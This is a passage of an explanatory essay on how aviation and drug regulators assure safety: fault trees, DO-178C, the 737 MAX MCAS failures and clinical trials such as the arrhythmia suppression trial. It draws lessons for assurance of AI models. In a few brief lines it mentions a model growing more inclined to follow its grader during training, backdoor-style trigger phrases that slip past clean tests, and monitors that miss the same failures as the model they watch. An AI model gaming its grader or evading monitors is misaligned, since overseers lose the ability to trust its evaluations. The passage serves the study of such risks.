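Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose that 1% of A1 failures have a cause, such as a small fire, that also disables the component behind L1. That route alone would contribute 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, more than all seven combinations in the table. The FAA therefore asks engineers to look for shared causes by examining equipment installed close together, events such as a burst tyre that could damage several systems at once, and mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

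Engineers do not assign a probability to crew error in the fault tree, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify. They may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if the crew can recognize it and the response does not overload them. That assumption failed in the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Software gets a process instead of a number

Unlike a hydraulic pump, which wears out at a rate engineers can measure, software fails because of faults that were there from the start. A fault appears whenever the inputs reach it. Two computers running the same program will usually fail on the same inputs, so a second copy gives little protection against a programming error.

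The FAA uses probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and says that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough by itself if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For mistakes in requirements, design and code, it relies on development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. Engineers used to find such errors by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all their possible states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests, and chatbot developers face the same obstacle.

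For software, the accepted standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, and a program's level depends on the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change its decision by itself |
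| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

The objectives are mostly things to check and document. For example, requirements must be accurate and consistent, and the developer must be able to trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. At level A, someone other than the author has to verify 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 5 of 62 at level C. A supplement to the standard lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests, but no level requires a proof.

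Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If a piece of code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Suppose a program opens a valve only if conditions a, b and c are all true. Level B requires two tests, one where the valve opens and one where it stays shut. Level A requires at least four, one with all three conditions true and one for each condition in which only that condition is false. Testing every combination would take eight tests, and that number doubles with each added condition.

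DO-178C states that its software levels do not imply failure rates, so engineers cannot enter "level A" in a fault tree as though it were a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Meeting the level A objectives probably removes many errors, but nobody has the data to estimate the remaining failure rate.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, criticized this arrangement as it stood in the standard's previous edition. The authorities required assurance that certain failures were unlikely over the whole life of an aircraft type, but did not ask anyone to estimate how likely the software was to cause them. Bertolino and Strigini accepted that certification may push developers to do better work, but called it "not a sound decision-making process".

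### Why nobody measures the rate instead

An obvious alternative would be to run the software until the statistics are good enough. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long that would take. They considered a system that must have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure μ satisfies

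1 − e^(−10/μ) = 10⁻⁹,

which gives μ ≈ 10¹⁰ hours. A tester who runs one unit and waits for a single failure would expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units running at once, the wait is still 114 years. One failure is also the least that such a test can observe, and a reliable estimate would need more.

Their requirement works out to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the FAA's limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 34 years with 10,000 units running continuously.

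Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. The first is to model how a program improves as its developers fix it. They took data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

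The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and a voting mechanism overrules any version that disagrees with the other two. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers working separately can misread the same requirement or mishandle the same hard case. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

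Testing cannot easily show that the versions fail independently either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Someone who tested the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and might conclude that the versions were independent. Independence would imply a joint failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion hours, several hundred times lower than the true rate.

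The obstacle is smaller for systems that rarely have to act. Bertolino and Strigini consider the protection system of a nuclear power plant, which might have to act twice a year for 30 years. If it fails on 1 demand in 1,000, it has a 94% chance of handling all 60 demands, and a few thousand tests without a failure are enough to support that failure rate. Flight software, by contrast, may process ten or more inputs a second throughout a flight.

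A chatbot's developer can test more quickly than an aircraft manufacturer. It can run thousands of copies at once, and each answer takes seconds, so 10 million tests may be feasible. But someone has to decide whether each answer is acceptable, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. Heavier public use also means more failures at the same failure rate, as a larger fleet does for aircraft.

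Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate λ, treating every value as equally plausible, and then watches the program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The assessor's belief about λ now has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), and the probability of surviving a further t hours is

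∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So after any clean run, the program has an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. To be 90% confident that software will get through 10 million hours, this assessor would need 90 million clean hours beforehand. An assessor who begins with good reason to expect a low failure rate needs less testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of such reasons, including the program's structure and the quality of the engineering. They concluded that combining all the available evidence helps but still falls far short of what is needed.

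### The chance that a program has no faults

If testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the alternative is to argue that the program contains no relevant fault. Bertolino and Strigini think most practitioners have this argument in mind. In their experience, people who approve life-critical software think an extra review makes the software more likely to be free of dangerous defects, rather than lowering its failure rate by some amount.

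That belief can have a probability. Let P be the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it has no fault that matters for safety. Let θ be its failure probability on each flight if it is not perfect. The probability that it survives T flights is then

P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)ᵀ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, while P stays the same. Bertolino and Strigini consider a fleet of 400 airliners, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in total. If the assessor knows only that θ is 10⁻⁷, which would be impressive to establish by testing, there is still a 30% chance of at least one failure. An assessor who is 90% sure that the program is perfect can put that chance at 10% or less, whatever θ is.

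The claim that a program is perfect is a worst-case claim, because a perfect program handles every input correctly. The assessor gives this claim a probability below 1. Unlike a failure rate, the claim does not depend on which inputs arrive, and if it is true, an adversary has no fault to find. It therefore avoids the weakness that the trigger phrase exposed in the developer's 100,000 clean tests.

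It also doesn't show how bad the program is if it is imperfect. Bertolino and Strigini mention two carefully developed programs that had serious faults. The Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a bug that had more than a 1% chance of causing an error at start-up, and the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane defect, so they recommend statistical testing even for software that its developers believe is perfect.

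Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to combine such a probability with test results. They considered systems with two channels, such as a complex main safety system and a simple backup, where an accident happens only if both fail on the same occasion. Multiplying the two failure rates could underestimate the risk, because the conditions that make one channel fail may also make the other fail. They instead multiplied the main channel's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault. Whether the backup contains a fault does not change from one occasion to the next, so a fault is no more likely on the occasions when the main channel fails. They assumed the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does.

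Suppose 30,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the main channel, and the assessor puts the chance that the "possibly perfect" backup has a fault at 1 in 1,000. The system's failure rate per demand is then at most 1 in 10 million. Showing that by testing alone would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini had already argued that such a figure needs statistics, such as how many similar programs from the same company turned out to be free of faults. There are usually too few similar programs, and nobody was collecting the records. Bertolino and Strigini considered claims of perfection plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for particular kinds of failure that a formal proof rules out. Most large software has a negligible chance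 of being free of defects. Littlewood and Rushby's argument therefore depends on a simple second channel, which a developer may be able to build around a complicated system but cannot make out of the system itself.

The assessor may also be wrong about both channels for the same reason. Suppose there is 1 chance in 10,000 that both follow the same mistaken requirement, and that if they do, they fail together on 1% of demands. This alone adds a failure probability of 1 in a million, ten times the figure the multiplication gave. Littlewood and Rushby recognized that an assessor's doubts about the two numbers may be linked, and their product can be relied on only after allowing for that.

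A proof would not remove this last problem, because a program can meet its written specification even if the specification is mistaken.

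## What does aviation's method depend on, and why did it fail on the 737 MAX?

Much of the evidence that the FAA accepts for flight software is process records and engineering judgement, and airliners still crash very rarely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, puts the recent worldwide average at one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At least six conditions help to make such evidence informative:

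- Designs change slowly, so most of what engineers learn about one model still applies to the next.
- Fleets build up long service records, which reveal faults that tests missed.
- Aircraft fly in a well-charted environment, whose gusts, ice and temperatures engineers have measured for decades.
- Investigators publish the causes of accidents, so every manufacturer can correct the same fault.
- Separate parts mostly fail independently, which makes a backup worth having.
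- A regulator outside the company checks the argument.

### Learning from service

In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer (2024) argues that service experience matters more than tests. Every engineering test or model simplifies real conditions, so even the most rigorous assessment can miss an error, and assessment alone can't explain why modern airliners are so reliable. Downer credits manufacturers' practice of keeping designs stable and learning from long experience with the aircraft in service. He therefore thinks aviation's practices transfer poorly to other technologies, and that understanding why airliners rarely crash should make people less confident about nuclear reactors.

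The historical record fits the idea that the industry learned from service. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial accidents, roughly one for every million miles flown (Downer, 2017, *Book Review*). If an average flight today covers about 1,000 miles, the current rate is roughly one fatal accident per 2.5 to 3 billion miles. But better tests and engineering would also have lowered the rate, so the trend alone cannot show how much the industry learned from service.

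The strongest objection is probably that some very new designs have been safe from the start. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 as the company's first airliner with electronic flight controls, and it flew for 18 years before passengers died in a crash. If manufacturers learned mainly from service, we would expect a new type to have more accidents because of its novelty. Downer's emphasis on stability partly answers this, since the 777 inherited much from earlier aircraft, and Airbus had already been flying electronic controls for years. Concorde, a much more radical design with a small fleet, had a fatal crash within 100,000 flights. These are single cases, and neither settles much. Tests may work well when engineers only need to know how a new aircraft differs from one they already understand, if they identify the differences that matter.

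### The safety argument for MCAS

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing needed MCAS to meet a rule on control forces near a stall. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS also made the MAX so similar to its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training.

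A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, one angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing's case for accepting this design amounted to five claims:

1. A mistaken activation moves the stabilizer by only a small amount.
2. The pilots will notice and correct it within about four seconds, every time it happens.
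3. In normal flight, a mistaken activation is therefore no worse than "major", the FAA's middle class of severity.
4. The FAA does not require a fault tree for a major condition, and it allows a single failure to cause one.
5. MCAS may therefore rely on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

The conclusion follows if the claims about the size of the movement and the pilots' response are true. AirlineRatings quotes the Indonesian investigators as judging that reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements", given Boeing's incorrect assumptions about the crew.

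The claim about the size of the movement became outdated during development. MCAS originally worked only at high speed, where it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6° per activation. Flight tests then showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5°. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any software version after the high-speed-only one. Boeing had concluded that high speed was still the critical case. Boeing's simulator tests of a mistaken activation stopped at 0.6°, as KNKT reports, and never included repeated activations.

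The claim about pilots came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognize a fault and three to react. MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.27° per second, or a little over 1° in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported these times. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight does not know which fault is coming. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual in early 2016, around the time it extended the system.

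The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, while Boeing had assumed about four seconds. After an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, the captain eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. On the accident flight, the captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of MCAS first activating, but MCAS kept moving the stabilizer until he used the trim switches ten seconds after it began. Near the end, the pilots were pulling with a force of 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for short periods, and could not hold altitude. The false reading had also set off a stall warning, and KNKT thinks this and several other simultaneous alerts obscured the cause.

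### What the severity class hid

Because Boeing classed the hazard as major, its engineers did not have to draw the fault tree that would have shown that MCAS relied on a single sensor. Suppose that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours, an invented rate that is just acceptable for a major condition. That rate is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. If MCAS had required two sensors to agree, and the sensors failed independently, both would give a false reading in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft's return to service.

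Boeing rated a mistaken activation as "hazardous" in a less common part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which the aircraft may fly. Failures in that class may occur at most once in 10 million hours. Boeing multiplied the system's failure rate by 1 in 1,000, the probability that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope, so the system could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

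The rules for updated aircraft also did not require Boeing to reassess the sensor, because they covered only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. Boeing had not changed the sensor, and MCAS did not affect it. But MCAS depended on the sensor, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending the rules to cover any part that affects a change.

Boeing analysed a worst case for the sensors, in which one failed completely while the other gave a false reading. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore missed that a single false reading, which crews had been able to handle on earlier models, was now much more dangerous. A worst-case guarantee would have had to cover every combination of sensor failures, but Boeing analysed only the one it thought was worst.

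FAA oversight was also weak. Boeing had about 1,500 people doing certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The office at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then delegated the review to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

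The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", and also pointed to commercial pressure (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), competition with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its schedule.

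### Would a proof have caught the error?

A proof that the code met its specification would almost certainly not have prevented the crashes. MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading and pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified. The mistakes were in the requirements and in the assumptions about pilots, neither of which the proof would have checked.

Trying to prove a broader claim might have helped. Suppose the specification had required that no single false sensor reading move the stabilizer further than a pilot could counter with the control column. Anyone who tried to prove this would soon have found the counterexample, because MCAS could activate repeatedly. But an engineer drawing a fault tree by hand would probably have found it too. Either method would have worked once someone had thought to ask how far one false reading could move the stabilizer.

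The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited the one-sensor design, but it did not apply because Boeing had judged that pilots would cope with a failure. An informal judgement about pilots therefore determined whether the strictest rule in the system was used. The same could happen wherever a developer's own estimate of severity determines how much evidence it must produce.

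### Deliberate attackers

None of this analysis covers deliberate attempts to make the sensor give a false reading. Aviation handles electronic attacks in a separate process, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE describe in DO-326A, known in Europe as ED-202A. The manufacturer identifies how an outsider could reach the aircraft's systems, such as through a maintenance laptop or the passengers' network. It then works out what an attacker could cause and grades the result on the same severity scale as ordinary failures.

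After that the two processes differ, because nobody can give a meaningful rate per flight hour for attacks. Engineers instead judge how hard the protections would be to defeat, and testers try to defeat them. European rules for large aircraft have included a security requirement since 2021. The FAA has imposed similar conditions on one aircraft type at a time, and in 2024 it proposed a general rule.

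This approach relies heavily on keeping strangers away from the flight computers, which only a few parties need to access. A public chatbot has to accept messages from strangers, so its developer cannot protect it in the same way.

### Rules for machine-learned components

DO-178C expects developers to trace software to its requirements, but they cannot do this for a neural network because no single weight implements a particular requirement. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the industry committee writing a new standard set out to explain why developers cannot reliably apply the existing ones. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), in the US transport department's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine-learning components with confidence.

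Europe has gone furthest with its rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, aiming to maintain the current level of safety. The agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes this phase of the agency's roadmap as running until 2027.

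The industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, has been delayed. EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, but by August of that year SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE lists companion papers on human factors and information security for December 2026, and one on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

EASA asks the developer to define an operational design domain instead of line-by-line requirements. This domain is the full range of conditions in which the component will work. The developer must show that the training and test data cover the domain and that the network performs well on data it has not seen. Monitoring and other safeguards must handle the remaining risk, including inputs from outside the domain. This approach is feasible for a small network that advises pilots on avoiding a collision, because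 its inputs are a few distances, angles and speeds. It would be much harder for a model that answers any question a person can type.

### A model replaced every few months

Aviation's method depends on slow change, and this is the condition that frontier AI models (the most capable at a given time) most clearly fail. Boeing could list the parts of the 737 that it had altered, and it still missed an interaction. Further training can alter every number in a network, so a developer has no unchanged parts for which it can safely reuse old evidence. The experiments on o3 showed that a model's tendency to follow its grader can grow within a single training run.

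Service records are a more mixed case. A chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day will answer about 1.8 billion in six months. If none of the answers fails, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 600 million. Few aircraft types could match that volume. But the bound holds only if people notice failures, and bad advice is far easier to overlook than a crash. The record also applies only to the model that produced it, although the developer can turn each failure it finds into a test for the next model.

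AI developers know less about the conditions their systems will face than aircraft designers know about flight conditions. Users invent new requests, adversaries look for unusual ones, and models that act on the internet interact with systems their developers have never seen. A developer could make those conditions more predictable by releasing a model for a narrow purpose, such as sorting a company's invoices.

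Accident investigation for AI is still largely voluntary. OpenAI let outside researchers help investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, but AI has no counterpart to the international convention under which KNKT investigated the Lion Air crash. Even in aviation, learning was slow. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA told airlines to give crews new instructions, but the second crash came four months later. The method took two accidents to find one fault, so it offers little protection against a failure that nobody can undo.

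Copies of a model are also unlikely to fail independently, since they all have the same weights. A second model that monitors the first may well miss the same things if it learned from similar data, so the developer would need to measure how often the two fail together before counting the monitor as a backup.

The MAX also shows that a regulator is not enough if its staff cannot examine the most important documents. Outside evaluators of AI models face a similar problem because they generally depend on developers for access to a model and time to test it. Governments could improve this without waiting for scientific advances by funding enough specialists and giving them a legal right to see the evidence.

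## How does medicine approve drugs whose mechanism is unknown?

Doctors have often prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for more than half a century, but researchers still disagree about why it helps, and about how paracetamol relieves pain.

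For most modern drugs, chemists can name the molecule the drug acts on, so the LessWrong commenter who wrote that nobody really knows how most drugs work was probably exaggerating. But knowing the molecule is not enough to know whether patients will live longer. Regulators can approve drugs without a full explanation of how they work because they mainly ask whether people who take the drug do better than similar people who don't.

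### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in cells and animals, mostly to find out what dose is poisonous. In the United States, it then sends the animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA reviewers have 30 days to allow or stop the first tests in people. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the phases that follow.

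| Phase | People | Length | What it can detect | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | The dose people tolerate and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Months to 2 years | Common side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and less common side effects | 25–30% |
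| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand | Open-ended | Some rarer or later side effects | – |

About 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, based on multiplying the shares that pass each phase. A company normally needs results from two large controlled trials before applying for approval.

In the strongest kind of controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. This tends to balance the two groups in age, illness and everything else, including factors nobody thought to measure. If one group does much better, the drug is the most likely reason, even if nobody can explain how it works.

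### Side effects that trials must miss

Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in the 1990s on how many patients a company should treat before approval. Their guideline, ICH E1, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 patients in total, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 treated for a year (European Medicines Agency, *Population Exposure*, 1995). Companies have typically studied about 1,700 patients before approval of an ordinary new medicine, and fewer than 500 before approval of one for a rare disease.

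The formula for the chance that n tests produce no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that none of n patients has a side effect with true rate p. The table shows this chance for the guideline's numbers.

| True rate of the side effect | Chance of no case among 1,500 patients | Chance of no case among 100 patients | Cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost zero | 37% | 10,000 |
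| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 99% | 100 |

The figures for 100 patients matter for harms that appear only after many months. If 100 patients go a year without a given side effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above 3%, and the guideline accepts this limit. Under the guideline, trials are also not expected to characterise side effects rarer than 1 in 1,000.

Trials can also miss a side effect that resembles an ordinary illness, even when they record the cases. Suppose 1% of a drug's intended patients would have a heart attack in a given year without it, and the drug doubles that rate. In a trial that followed 750 patients in each group for a year, we would expect 7 or 8 heart attacks on placebo and 15 on the drug. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, yet among a million users the drug would cause 10,000 heart attacks a year.

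### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, had a good mechanistic rationale. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach, and rofecoxib blocks only the other. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients published in 2000, it caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, but 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

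In a 2,586-patient trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, 46 patients on the drug and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years of treatment. At those rates, a million people taking rofecoxib for a year would suffer about 7,200 extra events. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

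The FDA acknowledges in *Step 5*, its guide to monitoring after approval, that it is impossible to know everything about a drug's safety when the drug is approved. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, but a doctor whose elderly arthritis patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame the patient's painkiller. The FDA has therefore added a system called Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and health records for patterns that no single doctor would notice.

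Safety problems often emerge after approval. Alliance for Patient Access, an American advocacy group, cites a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third of them later had at least one withdrawal, new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or safety communication. The study counted 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

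The heart attacks rofecoxib caused were hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. In the 1980s, a persuasive account of how certain heart drugs worked led people to overlook a much larger harm.

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which its main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills unless someone delivers an electric shock. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that heart attack survivors with more extra beats had about four times the mortality of others. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very effectively, so it seemed they would prevent deaths. The FDA had approved both drugs for serious arrhythmias, and doctors began giving them to heart attack survivors who had few or no symptoms.

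The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the trial in 1987 to test this reasoning. It planned to enrol 4,400 recent heart attack survivors and follow them for three years. Before randomisation, each patient tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine), and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% continued. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had passed this step, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). These patients were then randomly assigned either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo, so everyone in the drug group was taking a drug that had already reduced their extra beats.

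The investigators were so confident that they designed the statistics to look only for benefit. The independent board that monitored the data added a warning threshold for harm before enrolment began. In September 1988 the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other, under coded labels that hid which group was which. It judged the numbers too small to act on. By April 1989 the threshold had been crossed, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, with only 15% of the expected deaths recorded. The final count for those two drugs, after an average of ten months, was:

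| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

These totals include eight patients whom doctors revived. The rates are 8.3% and 3.5%, so the drugs caused roughly one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients.

The board let testing of moricizine continue because early results slightly favoured it, but had the trial redesigned so that patients were also randomly assigned to moricizine or placebo for the first two weeks of treatment. In those two weeks, 17 patients died on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The original design could not have shown this difference because every patient took an active drug in the opening stage.

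Companies had already gathered data on more than 3,000 patients taking encainide or flecainide, but these data gave no indication of the danger, as Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*. When a heart patient dies of an arrhythmia, the death looks like a result of heart disease, so only a comparison with similar untreated patients can reveal the excess deaths. The investigators established the harm without being able to explain it. A later analysis found that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after one type of heart attack and by only 1.7 after another. According to *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*, this suggests that the drugs were dangerous in combination with a poor blood supply to the heart.

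### Why medicine ranks trials above mechanisms

Medical textbooks often cite this trial to justify ranking kinds of evidence. Williamson's *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (2019) describes two such rankings. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms at the lowest level, and a ranking used to train doctors in New York puts animal and laboratory research below expert opinion. Supporters of these rankings argue that the body is too complicated for anyone to be sure they have found every relevant mechanism, and that randomised trials are less prone to bias.

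The philosopher Bennett Holman reads the arrhythmia case differently. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes his account. Experts had disagreed about the theory all along, and one of its leading proponents had warned that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. The FDA and drug companies then held a conference to decide what companies had to prove. Its chairman, who had industry funding, steered it towards accepting a reduction in extra beats as sufficient, without evidence on deaths. On Holman's account, the error was that commercial pressure led to an easy measurement being accepted in place of the outcome that mattered.

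Both readings count against relying on an intermediate measurement alone. They differ on whether mechanistic reasoning was at fault or companies suppressed the doubts that good mechanistic reasoning had raised. Holman's history makes the second reading plausible, though nobody in the dispute had predicted how large the harm would be, and measuring it took a trial.

### Carrying a result to new patients

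A trial shows a drug's effects only in the people who took part, and they may differ from the patients who later take it. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) notes that researchers sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients in ordinary use. Many philosophers think that judging whether a trial's result applies to patients unlike those who took part requires knowledge of mechanisms.

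According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, which Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007, establishing that one thing causes another in medicine normally requires establishing both that the two are correlated after allowing for other explanations and that a mechanism exists which could account for the correlation. Researchers don't need to know how the mechanism works in detail. In Williamson's example, two large studies found a correlation between heavy mobile phone use and certain cancers. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not consider the link established.

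The thesis also offers a way to extend a trial's result. If the same mechanism operates in the new patients, the result should carry over. Howick and colleagues raise four objections:

- Knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, as the arrhythmia trial showed.
- Much of that knowledge comes from tightly controlled laboratories and may not hold outside them.
- Mechanisms can behave paradoxically.
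- To know that the mechanism is the same in the new patients, one must already know how it works in them, and in that case the trial was hardly needed. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the "extrapolator's circle".

Steel's answer is to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the two groups are most likely to differ. Howick and colleagues accept that this sometimes helps, but they give the example of a nutrition programme that reduced severe child malnutrition in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, while a similar one in Bangladesh had little effect. The children's bodies presumably worked the same way in both places, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law often ran the kitchen, and families shared out the extra food. Comparing only the biology would have missed this.

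Supporters of interpretability make the same kind of inference about AI. A developer who has seen a model refuse dangerous requests in English might hope to show that the same internal computation produces its refusals in Swahili, and so extend the result to requests that nobody tested. Steel's circle is less of an obstacle here than in medicine, because researchers can record everything inside a network on any input they choose. But they can't test every input, and an adversary may find one on which a different part of the network determines the output.

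### The cost of waiting

The main argument against demanding more evidence is that patients suffer while they wait. In 1981, a large American trial found that the drug propranolol cut deaths among recent heart attack survivors from 9.8% to 7.2% over about two years. If 100,000 people a year could benefit from such a drug, each year of delay would lead to about 2,600 more deaths. By the rule of three, ruling out a fatal side effect that strikes 1 in 10,000 patients would take a trial of about 30,000 in which nobody had it. That side effect would kill about 10 of the 100,000, so delaying the drug for a year to run the larger trial would do far more harm than good.

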